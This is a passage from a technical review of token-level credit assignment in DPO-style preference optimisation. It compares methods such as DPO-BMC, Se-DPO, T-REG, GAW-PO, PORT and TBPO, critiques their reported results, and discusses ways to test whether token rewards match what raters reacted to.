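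The loss would do little to correct such rewards, because if line breaks get an extra two points in each solution, the difference between the solutions stays the same. The picture also shows rewards standardised to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so it doesn't show the original size of the rewards on the line breaks.

A line break can be the right place for credit. Formatting correlates with people's ratings of chat responses, and a rater may well prefer an answer because it has short paragraphs. When an answer key determines the label for a pair of mathematics responses, layout cannot be the reason for the label, but it may still predict the label if the models that solve more problems also use more line breaks.

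Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a different fault. Their held-out example asked for the first number when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are put in descending order. The DPO-trained model gave a low reward to the wrong answer, "13", but nearly uniform rewards to the other tokens. Their method, DPO-BMC, gave higher rewards to "descending order" and penalised the wrong tokens more clearly. The higher reward for "descending order" isn't clearly better localisation, because the phrase comes from the question and an answer could use it and still name the wrong number.

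DPO-BMC changes both the data and the loss. GPT-4 first rewrites the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide and changing only what seems wrong. The rewrite replaces the preferred response in training, so the two texts differ mainly in the words GPT-4 changed. The loss then gives each differing token the weight

$$1+\min\!\left(\frac{1}{p_t},\,\delta\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the token's current probability and $\delta$ is a limit. All other tokens have a weight of 1. With $\delta$ at 3, which worked best in their tests, a differing token counts between two and four times as much as a shared one, and unlikely tokens count most.

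| Training | Question answering (%) | Mathematics (%) | AlpacaEval, length-corrected wins (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| DPO on rewritten pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| New weights on original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Both (DPO-BMC) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

The first two columns each average four benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the last column is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Rewriting the pairs helped more than the weights on all three measures. This fits the idea that DPO learns more from pairs that differ in few words, though the rewrites also reflect GPT-4's judgment of what was wrong with each response.

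Jiang and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the preferred response the higher total reward. DPO did so for 72.19 per cent of held-out pairs and DPO-BMC for 73.60 per cent. Their claim about individual tokens rests on the one coloured pair about sorting numbers.

### Do the rewards settle during training?

These examples each show a model at one moment, whereas *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked implicit token rewards through training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,000 preference pairs and examined 200 texts at 15 evenly spaced points during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit rewards changed considerably. Of the tokens in the top fifth early on, 56 per cent were still there at the end.

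Zhao and colleagues conclude that the noisy credit in the line-break example reflects an early stage of training, not an inherent limit of implicit rewards. The ranking became more like the final one as training went on, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final ranking necessarily matches itself and neighbouring checkpoints usually give similar rankings. In their main experiments, the learning rate also fell towards zero, which slows every change in the model. If the small run used the same schedule, its ranking would have had to settle whether or not it was right. Zhao and colleagues don't show that the model in the line-break example was at an early stage, or that more training would have moved its credit to the numbers.

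They also measured how much each token's reward varied over the second half of training. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy at that position, as we would expect from the arithmetic of logarithms. The correlation was strongest for tokens with small rewards and faded for tokens with large ones.

#### Turning the rewards into weights

Se-DPO uses these measurements to decide how much each token should count in the DPO loss. It replaces the plain sum of implicit rewards with $\sum_t c_t\hat r_t$, where $c_t$ is the token's credit. Suppose each $\hat r_t$ is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus an independent error with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If we hold $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ fixed, the weighted sum varies least when

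$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

A token should therefore count for more if its reward is large and for less if that reward is unreliable. Neither quantity can be observed, so Zhao and colleagues use the current size of the implicit reward in place of $|r_t^*|$ and the reference model's entropy as a guide to $\sigma_t^2$. A network with 16 hidden units turns these two numbers into a credit for each token, and the credits are rescaled to average 1 within each response. The network trains together with the language model. For roughly the first 4 per cent of training, every token has a credit of 1.

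This uses the model's own changes as the evidence for what matters. Suppose the greeting has an implicit reward of 0.3, the figure has 0.1, and both are equally reliable. The formula gives them credits of 1.5 and 0.5, so they contribute 0.45 and 0.05 to the weighted score. The greeting's implicit reward is three times the figure's, but its contribution is nine times as large. If the greeting's probability changed first only because the greeting was easy to learn, the method could entrench that advantage.

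The credits themselves kept changing. In a separate run, only 33.6 per cent of the tokens whose credits were in the top fifth early in the run were still there at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

#### What Se-DPO's results support

For the main experiments, each language model generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model, ArmoRM or PairRM, selected the best and worst answers as a preference pair. The table compares ordinary DPO with Se-DPO and a "static" version that freezes the credits after the first 4 per cent of training. Each cell lists results in the order DPO, static, Se-DPO.

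| Model and labeller | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Arena-Hard wins (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 42.3 / 47.2 | 30.4 / 31.2 / 42.6 | 8.0 / 8.0 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.2 / 50.6 | 36.2 / 38.3 / 43.3 | 8.2 / 8.1 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 30.1 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 23.8 / 28.8 | 7.9 / 7.8 / 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.2 / 44.4 | 26.4 / 27.3 / 29.6 | 8.0 / 7.9 / 7.9 |

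Se-DPO won more comparisons than DPO in every setting on the first two benchmarks. Its largest gain over DPO on AlpacaEval came with Llama 3 8B and ArmoRM. It still led there by 47.4 to 38.2 per cent after a correction for length, so longer answers don't explain the gain. Se-DPO added about 7 per cent to the training time in the one setting Zhao and colleagues measured.

On MT-Bench, which averages absolute ratings, both Llama 3 8B models scored below DPO and below the original model, which scored 7.9. The PairRM version scored 9.62 in writing and 9.57 in the humanities, but only 4.50 in reasoning, 4.60 in coding and 3.90 in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They don't break down DPO's score by category, so we can't tell which categories got worse. But the low scores are in subjects where a single wrong token can spoil an answer, and good credit assignment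 ought to help there.

Zhao and colleagues see the static version's weak results as evidence that credit must evolve with the model. The comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the static version fixes its credits when the implicit rewards are still close to zero. Frozen credits from a fully trained DPO model would be a fairer test.

Their results for different starting points also fit poorly with the idea that early noise was the main problem. If credits improve as the ranking settles, it should help to wait before using them. With Llama 3.2 3B, waiting until 20 or 50 per cent of the way through training gave Arena-Hard win rates of 22.8 and 25.2 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent when starting at the usual 4 per cent. Late starts leave less time to use the credits, which could account for some of the drop. Line breaks in poems could also still receive extra learned credit,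 which Zhao and colleagues reasonably attribute to their role in the structure.

A ranking of tokens can stabilise and still be wrong. A model could consistently give the greeting the most credit when the rater had chosen the response for its figure, and later checkpoints would repeat the mistake. Here the rater was a program, so researchers could easily have tested the ranking by editing the most credited tokens and rerunning the program to see whether its choice changed.

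### Does the reward follow the meaning or the wording?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared DPO's implicit reward models with ordinary ones, training both from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's exact tokens.

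Suppose each response is one word long, the label prefers "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the network's last layer, which has separate weights for each word in the vocabulary. Training raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves the weights for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit reward model ranks unseen words no better than chance. An ordinary reward model can do better if the network already represents "Sure" as similar to "Yes".

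With longer responses, the outcome can be worse than a tie. Probabilities at each position must add up to one, so raising the preferred word's probability lowers the probability of words that could have replaced it, often including a good synonym.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Ordinary and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained on only eight responses repeated across prompts, which makes memorising the wording unusually easy.

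The effect was milder when six models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained on realistic data from UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI preferences also used in the Q-RM experiments.

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated pairs | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

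The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so they aren't simply worse at judging responses. Razin and colleagues also tested the suggestion that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle that required a route visiting every point in a network once, implicit models ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly but could not write a single correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the proportional change in a response's probability, so a route whose probability rises tenfold gets a substantial reward even if the model would still almost never write it.

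These tests all concern the total reward of a response, and Razin and colleagues did not examine credit for its parts. Their results still suggest a problem with treating token rewards as the rater's reasons. A rater who rejected "348,000 km" because it was false would presumably reject "348 thousand kilometres" too, but a model that has learned to avoid the first string of tokens might not penalize the second at all. If a rater simply disliked the phrase "Great question!", however, sensitivity to the exact words could accurately reflect her objection. Researchers could distinguish these cases by paraphrasing the credited words and having both the rater and the model evaluate the response again.

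## What does weighting tokens inside the preference loss change?

DPO gives every token of a rejected response the same weight, so a correct sentence counts against the response as much as the mistake beside it. Several methods instead put a weight on each token's log-ratio, as Se-DPO does with its learned credits. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio, which is the implicit token reward before scaling by $\beta$. With weights $c_t$ on the preferred response and $d_t$ on the rejected one, the loss is

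$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big(\sum_t c_t\,\ell_t^{w} - \sum_t d_t\,\ell_t^{l}\Big).$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If we treat the weights as constants, each training step moves the model in the direction

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t c_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{w}) - \sum_t d_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{l})\Big].$$

The minus sign before the second sum comes from the preference label, so the loss pushes down every token in the rejected response that has a positive weight. A weight of 0.1 makes the push ten times weaker than a weight of 1 but doesn't reverse it. Encouraging a good token in a rejected response would require a negative weight, and none of the weighted losses below uses one.

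Suppose a rater rejects "The Moon is smaller than Earth, and it is 348,000 km away" because the distance is wrong. Each half counts as five tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the correct first half gets a weight of 0.2. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down a token's probability at the start, and once every rejected token's log-ratio has fallen to −1 with the preferred response unchanged.

| Moment | Loss | Push on each token, first half | Push on each token, second half |
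|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Start | Weighted | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Later | DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Later | Weighted | 0.007 | 0.035 |

Later gradient updates to the second half, which contains the error, differ because the factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends on all the weights. The weighted log-ratios add up to −6 instead of −10, so the margin $m$ is smaller, $\sigma(-m)$ stays larger, and those updates are larger.

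Weighting also reduces the total push on the rejected response, from 0.5 to 0.3 at the start of training. A constant weight of 0.6 on all ten tokens would do the same without identifying any of them as correct. A constant weight can even encourage good text that both responses share. If they open with the same words, DPO pushes those words up and down equally, so the pushes cancel. Applying a weight of 0.6 to the rejected copy alone leaves 40% of the upward push.

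### Prompting for better and worse answers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get token rewards from the reference model by prompting it in two ways. Both prompts contain the question and an answer. One asks for a rewrite that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other asks for the opposite. The researchers don't generate either rewrite. They feed in the original answer after each prompt and record the probability of every token, which takes two passes through the model. If a token has probability $p_+$ after the first prompt and $p_-$ after the second, its reward is

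$$\hat r_t = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_+}{p_-}\Big) - \frac12 = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-} - \frac12.$$

If "348,000" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, it gets −0.25. The reward always lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

This calculation doesn't use the preference label, so an answer gets the same token rewards whether the rater chose it or rejected it. If the rater preferred the first Moon response because she believed its figure, a model that has learned the true distance may still give the figure a negative reward. That could improve the model's answers, but the reward would reflect what the model has learned rather than the rater's judgment of the figure.

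T-REG leaves the DPO loss unweighted and adds a second term for both responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\sum_t \hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t).$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the one in DPO's own gradient, held constant here. When the added term's gradient is combined with DPO's, the push on a preferred token is proportional to $1+\alpha\hat r_t$, and on a rejected token to $-(1-\alpha\hat r_t)$. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so the effective weights always lie between 0.75 and 1.25. T-REG is therefore very close to a mildly weighted DPO loss, and the correct half of the rejected Moon response would still get at least three quarters of the usual downward push. Zhou and colleagues describe the added term as raising the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowering that of tokens with negative ones,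 but the sign of the reward decides the direction only where the two responses share an opening and the DPO terms cancel.

The reward model ArmoRM was used to choose the training pairs from the language model's own answers, as in some of the Se-DPO experiments. These results are for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-corrected wins (%) | Arena-Hard wins (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 |
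| T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| T-REG without the factor $\sigma(-m)$ | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| T-REG with token rewards from DPO | 49.8 | 36.9 |
| DPO plus imitation of the preferred response | 46.0 | 32.7 |

With Gemma 2 9B, the gains over DPO were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 points.

None of the ablations shuffles the token rewards or replaces them with a constant. The imitation variant comes closest, since it gives every preferred token the same positive reward. Its proper comparison is the third row, which also lacks the $\sigma(-m)$ factor and scores 2.0 and 2.4 points higher. This is some evidence that the token rewards contain useful information, although the imitation variant also leaves out the rejected response. Removing the factor lowered scores more than changing the source of the token rewards did, so much of T-REG's gain depends on when the added term is strong, not only on which tokens it favours.

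Zhou and colleagues judged localisation by colouring three responses according to implicit token reward. In one example, the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" capitalised, but the response was entirely in capitals. The DPO-trained model gave it a positive reward, while the T-REG model gave it a negative one. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative test and knew of no benchmark for one. Their examples also concern whether a response was correct, which may not be what decided a preference label.

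### Contrasting models, and taking the sign from the label

TIS-DPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets its token weights from two contrasting models. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) says a developer can create these models by prompting or by training them separately. Its re-implementation uses DPO to train one model on the preference labels and the other on the same labels reversed. The difference between a token's log-probabilities under the two models, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5, sets the token's weight. A token that is more probable under the first model than the second counts for more in a preferred response and for less in a rejected one.

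Unlike T-REG's token rewards, these weights depend on the labels. They also carry over any errors in how DPO assigns credit to tokens. If the first model has learned to favour "Great question!" and not the figure, TIS-DPO will give the greeting more weight, even if the rater chose the response for its figure.

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, prompt one model to be helpful or unhelpful and measure how much each token's log-probability differs between the two prompts. They rescale the absolute difference to a score $S_t$ between 0 and 1. They then set the token's reward to $+S_t$ in a preferred response and $-S_t$ in a rejected one, or to zero if the score is below a threshold.

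In the rejected Moon response, "smaller" might be more likely under the helpful prompt and "348,000" more likely under the unhelpful one, by equal amounts. Both tokens then get the same negative reward, because taking the absolute value discards the sign that distinguished the true claim from the false one.

LLMdoctor uses its token rewards to train a small model that adjusts a larger model's token probabilities during generation, rather than to weight a DPO loss. With GPT-4o judging responses to 300 prompts, its win rate against DPO was 61.0 per cent, counting ties as half a win, and 56.6 per cent without the threshold. Restricting the rewards to fewer tokens evidently helped, but we would need a run with the same number of randomly chosen tokens to know whether it mattered which tokens were chosen.

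### Comparing the directions of updates

GAW-PO starts from a side effect of training. Lowering the probability of a rejected token changes parameters that the model also uses for the preferred response. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability and $g^+$ is a gradient for the preferred response, a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_t$ changes the preferred response's log-probability by roughly

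$$-\eta\,\langle g_t, g^+\rangle.$$

A large positive product means that penalizing the token would also harm the preferred response. A negative product means it would help. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate this product twice, once with the preferred response from the same pair and once with the average over all preferred responses in the dataset. (They rescale the preferred tokens' gradients so that a few surprising words don't dominate.) The larger product becomes the token's score $s_t$, and its weight is

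$$d_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big).$$

Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1. Rejected tokens' weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, a narrower range than the 0 to 1 the paper describes, because the fraction stays between −1 and 1. Every rejected token therefore loses at least a quarter of its usual penalty, and the heaviest weight within one rejected response is at most 2.7 times the lightest.

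If both Moon responses mention that the Moon is smaller than Earth, those words in the rejected response should get weights near the bottom of the range. "348,000" conflicts with the preferred response's "384,000" and should get a heavier weight. But "roughly" could conflict with "about" in the same way, even if no rater would care which word a response used. The weights measure whether a token's update conflicts with the preferred response, and that conflict may not be why the rater rejected the other response.

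Calculating full gradients for every token would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues calculate gradients only for an adapter, a small set of parameters that they add to the model but never train. The calculation took about 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 preference pairs, compared with about 40 GPU-hours for one training run.

#### Learning rates and constant weights

The main comparison used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 per cent, TIS-DPO 41.34 and DPO 41.02. One reasoning benchmark, BBH, accounts for 0.40 points of GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead over DPO. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points lower than DPO.

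This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO used $2\times10^{-6}$. In another experiment, both methods used the higher rate, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.2 down to 0.002. They performed similarly at large values of $\beta$, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison, but differed at small values, where the loss restrains the model less. DPO did best around 0.02. At 0.002, it had lost almost all its ability, while GAW-PO reached its highest average.

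Dutulescu and colleagues then replaced the weights at $\beta = 0.002$ with a constant or with random numbers.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average (%) | HumanEval+ (code, %) | BBH (reasoning, %) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 |
| Constant, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 |

A constant weight was enough to prevent most of DPO's collapse, so most of the added stability came from penalizing rejected responses less. Using gradients to set the weights added another 2.09 points on average, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ score also depended heavily on how the dataset was averaged. Replacing the single dataset average with two cluster averages lowered it to 63.01 per cent, about the level of constant weights, but with four clusters it was 75.63 per cent.

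The random weights vary over a much wider range than the gradient-based weights, which may partly explain why they score lower. Shuffling each response's gradient-based weights among its tokens instead would avoid this difference. The gradient-based weights still score higher than constant weights, which add no such noise, and this is reasonable evidence that the gradients help identify which tokens to penalize.

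The weights in the published examples look sensible. In one, the response should have been a bare JSON array but began with the marks that open a code block. The opening marks got a heavy weight and the closing ones a lighter weight, perhaps because a model that has opened a code block will naturally close it. In another, "acid" had a low weight where it described an oxide correctly and a high weight where it did not. The examples are three responses chosen for display, and no rater marked them.

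### Penalizing unexpected confidence

*TLRS-DPO* adds a penalty to the DPO loss for rejected tokens whose log-ratios are unusually high. It turns each log-ratio into a risk $r_t$ that can't be negative, for example by replacing negative values with zero, and selects the tokens above

$$\tau = \mathrm{median}(r) + \kappa\,\mathrm{median}\,|r_t-\mathrm{median}(r)|.$$

If five tokens have risks of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and $\kappa$ is 3, the threshold is 0.5 and only the last token gets the extra penalty. The loss adds the average risk of the selected tokens to DPO's ordinary penalty, so training pushes their probabilities down harder, although the paper's introduction describes the method as down-weighting risky tokens. The added term grows during training.

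The threshold can stop filtering out low-risk tokens once training has made progress. Suppose negative log-ratios count as zero risk, and more than half of the rejected tokens have become less likely than under the reference model. Both medians are then zero, and so is the threshold, so every token with a positive log-ratio gets the penalty, however small the log-ratio. A smoother function for turning log-ratios into risks would avoid this.

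*TLRS-DPO* reports a win rate of 73.4 per cent on AlpacaEval, against 62.8 for DPO. On a subset of GSM8K, its accuracy was 80.7 per cent, against 72.4 for DPO. Removing the token scores lowered accuracy to 75.1, still above DPO, but the paper did not test a version that penalized random tokens. It also reports lower average risk after training, but the loss penalizes that risk. Its coloured examples show high risk scores on an invented phrase, wrong numbers and unsafe advice, but the paper does not count how often the scores are wrong.

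### Allowing for wrong labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, start from a different problem. Some preference labels are wrong, and training on them pushes the model the wrong way. They derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the gradient, and show that the weights that minimise it, together with a penalty for straying from equal weights, are proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big),$$

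where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is reversed, $\|\nabla\delta_t\|$ is the size of the gradient at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The probability $\eta$ belongs to the pair as a whole. Within a pair, a position gets less weight only because its gradient is large, so even the ideal weights contain nothing about which words a rater disliked.

Both quantities are hard to obtain during training. Zhu and colleagues therefore rank every token in the batch by its probability and use

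$$w_t = \gamma\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big),$$

where $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the preferred and rejected tokens at position $t$. The correlation between the difference in ranks and the quantity it replaces was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so the ranks account for about a fifth of its variation.

Each weight applies to the same position in both responses, even though the words there may be unrelated. If we count words as tokens in the original Moon pair, "348,000" is sixth in the preferred response and shares its weight with "from" in the rejected one. "384,000" shares its weight with "Moon". Adding a greeting to one response would change all the pairings.

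With the values used in the experiments, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so every token counts for more than it does in DPO. Multiplying every weight by 1.5 is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.5, so plain DPO with that larger $\beta$ would be a useful control. The paper's main comparisons are with whole-response methods and don't include this control or one with random weights.

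PORT's gains over DPO are large when many labels are wrong. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, Llama 2 7B won 67.6 per cent of comparisons after training with PORT and 56.8 per cent after training with DPO. SamS, which selects training pairs but weights their tokens equally, reached 64.8 per cent. With Qwen3-4B, SamS scored slightly higher than PORT, at 53.8 per cent against 53.6. Discarding doubtful pairs or giving them less weight may therefore provide much of the benefit without assigning credit to individual tokens.

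### Changing the preference model

TDPO, an early token-level version of DPO that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, gives every token the same weight. As *TokenRatio* summarises its derivation, a token's advantage under the reference model is

$$A_t = \beta\,\ell_t + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

once the trained model has reached the optimum. The second term measures how far the two models' predictions differ at that point in the text. It depends on the text so far but not on which token comes next, so after "About" it is the same for "384,000" and "348,000". TDPO adds up the advantages over each response and fits the difference to the usual whole-response label. When Zhou and colleagues ran two versions of it with Llama 3 8B, they scored 45.4 and 43.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, below DPO's 47.0.

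*TokenRatio* makes a more radical change. Its method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds separately at every position:

$$P(y_t^w \succ y_t^l \mid s_t^w, s_t^l) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w,y_t^w)-S(s_t^l,y_t^l)\big).$$

In one version, $S$ is the expected total reward from that token onwards if the reference model finishes the response. In the other, it is the token's advantage. Raters never compare individual tokens, so TBPO copies the whole-response label to each position. If the rater preferred the first response, its tenth token is treated as preferred to the other response's tenth token.

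We can use a minimal pair to test what this copying adds. Suppose a rater prefers "About 384,000 km" to "About 348,000 km" 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. We could assign the second response's penalty of 2 to the wrong figure or to the last token, and the whole-response labels would fit both equally well. The table uses the first version of $S$ to show how often the preferred response's token should win at each position.

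| Tokens compared | Penalty on the figure | Penalty on the last token | Copied label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "About" and "About" | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| "384,000" and "348,000" | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| "km" and "km" | 50% | 88% | 88% |

The copied label better fits the rewards that put the penalty on the last token, but the rater was never asked about "km", so that evidence comes entirely from the assumption. Neither set of rewards can match the first row, because the same token after the same text must tie with itself. In the version that uses advantages, "km" has an advantage of zero under both sets of rewards, so the copied label contradicts both.

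TBPO partly remedies this. In its first version, a small network estimates a baseline for each unfinished text, and the token's score is $\beta\ell_t$ plus that baseline. The baselines can then account for the whole two-point lead at "km", leaving "km" itself without credit. But the label constrains only the combined difference between the two positions, so how much of that difference goes to the token depends on how the networks train and on the other data.

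If each prompt had many responses, copying labels would show how often responses with a given opening win, which is a fair estimate of how promising that opening is. With only two responses per prompt, the model has to estimate most of these win rates by generalising from other prompts. *TokenRatio* reports better alignment, steadier training and more varied output than other methods, but these gains don't confirm that people's preferences follow its token-level formula.

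### How comparable are the results?

The table collects the methods. "Total" refers to whether the loss still uses the plain sum of a response's log-ratios.

| Method | Source of the weights | Additional models | Total preserved? | Main result | Evidence of localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REG | Prompts for better and worse rewrites | None | In the DPO term only | 3.8 points over DPO on AlpacaEval | Three coloured examples |
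| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | Two, unless prompted | No | 0.3 points over DPO in Dutulescu and colleagues' tests | – |
| LLMdoctor | Helpful and unhelpful prompts, with the label's sign | A small guiding model | No | 61.0% against DPO | No measurement in the main tests |
| GAW-PO | Agreement between gradients | An untrained adapter | No | 0.97 points over DPO on 11 benchmarks | Three coloured examples |
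| *TLRS-DPO* | High log-ratios in rejected responses | None | In the DPO term only | 10.6 points over DPO on AlpacaEval | Coloured examples |
| PORT | Ranks of token probabilities | None | No | 10.8 points over DPO with 30% of labels reversed | No measurement in the main tests |
| TDPO | Equal weights | None | Yes, with a divergence term added | Below DPO in Zhou and colleagues' tests | – |
| TBPO | Whole-response label copied to each position | A small baseline network in one version | No | Better alignment than its baselines | – |

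The reported gain from the same method varies widely between papers. *TLRS-DPO* re-implemented T-REG and found it 10.1 points ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard, more than twice the largest gain on that benchmark in the original paper by Zhou and colleagues. It also found TIS-DPO 7.4 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval, while Dutulescu and colleagues found an average lead of 0.3 points on their benchmarks. The models, data and tests differ, so these figures could all be right, but we can't use them to determine which weights are best.

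GAW-PO's results are the only ones here that include both constant and random weights. Its weights stay fixed throughout training, so shuffling them within each response would need no new gradient calculations. At roughly 40 GPU-hours per run, three shuffled runs would take about 120 GPU-hours.

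## How closely does the assigned credit match what raters reacted to?

Researchers can test whether a method credits the words behind a rater's choice by comparing the credit with spans that people marked, by planting an error in a text and checking whether the method assigns the penalty to it, or by editing the credited words and checking whether people's preference changes. These tests are more direct than benchmark scores, which can't show whether the method credited the right words.

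### Comparing credit with marked spans

Suppose a rater marks two tokens in a ten-token response as disliked. A method ranks all ten by token reward, lowest first, and the marked tokens come first and fourth. Precision at two is the share of the top two tokens that she marked. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the marked tokens. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen marked token ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one.

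| Measure | Calculation | Result | Average for random rankings | Same ranks among 100 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision at two | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AUC | (8 + 6) / (2 × 8) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The last column shows why AUC can overstate how well a method does on long responses. Two tokens that the rater never mentioned still rank above one that she marked, but the AUC is higher because there are 90 more harmless tokens at the bottom of the list.

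We should rank tokens by their signed rewards, with disliked words lowest and liked words highest. If we ignored the sign and ranked tokens only by the size of their rewards, a method could get a perfect score for finding "348,000" even if it rewarded the number instead of penalizing it.

Even a perfect result shows only that the assigned credit agrees with the marks, which may include text that didn't sway the rater and omit faults that can't be tied to a specific part of the text. A fair comparison would also report how well one person's marks match another's.

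### Planting an error

A researcher can instead change "384,000" to "348,000" in a correct text and check whether the changed token gets the lowest reward. The researcher then knows exactly where the error is without needing an annotator to find it.

The researcher should first check that the reward model's score fell after the error was planted. If it didn't, a method that assigns no blame to the wrong figure fails the test even though its result is accurate for the reward model. Planted words can also stand out because they are unexpected, as "250k" may have done in the salary example. And a method may easily find an error that the rater never noticed.

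### Editing the text and asking fresh raters

A researcher can test whether the credited words affected people's choices by changing those words and collecting new choices. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer the first Moon response. Another 100 people see the same pair, but with the words that received the most credit in that response edited, and 45 prefer it. A third group of 100 sees the response with an equally large edit to words that received little credit, and 66 prefer it. Editing the high-credit words lowered the response's share of choices by 25 percentage points, compared with 4 for the other edit, which would be good evidence that the method had found text that affected people's choices.

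Using new raters for each version prevents people from remembering their earlier answer and sticking to it, but the result then describes the group, not any one rater's reasons. The test can also miss text that mattered. If most people had two reasons for preferring a response, each sufficient on its own, such as its greeting and its brevity, removing either would change few choices. And a clumsy edit may make the response less appealing for reasons unrelated to the credited words.

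CH-Wang and colleagues have said they will release their dataset of marked spans and choices, which could be used to compare assigned credit with the marks and to run the editing test.

### What researchers have measured on chat responses

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) lists sources of token rewards, including reward models that score every token, attention weights, DPO-trained models and annotations by other AI systems. A limited search found no study that scored any of these against spans marked by the raters who gave the preference labels. For trained token rewards and DPO's implicit rewards, the available evidence on whether credit falls on the right tokens consists of examples with tokens coloured by reward.

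Some similar-looking checks don't measure whether the assigned credit matches what raters reacted to. *Text2Grad* (2025) gets token rewards from spans that GPT-4o marks in a response. It presents as a sign of high fidelity that fewer than 2.5 per cent of the spans failed to match the response word for word. This check catches invented quotations, but it would pass a span copied exactly from the wrong sentence.

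Marks by a language model are also an imperfect standard for checking assigned credit. Kasner and colleagues found that language models agreed only moderately with human annotators across three tasks, although they made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers. A model's marks may therefore help find errors and still be a poor guide to what a particular rater noticed.

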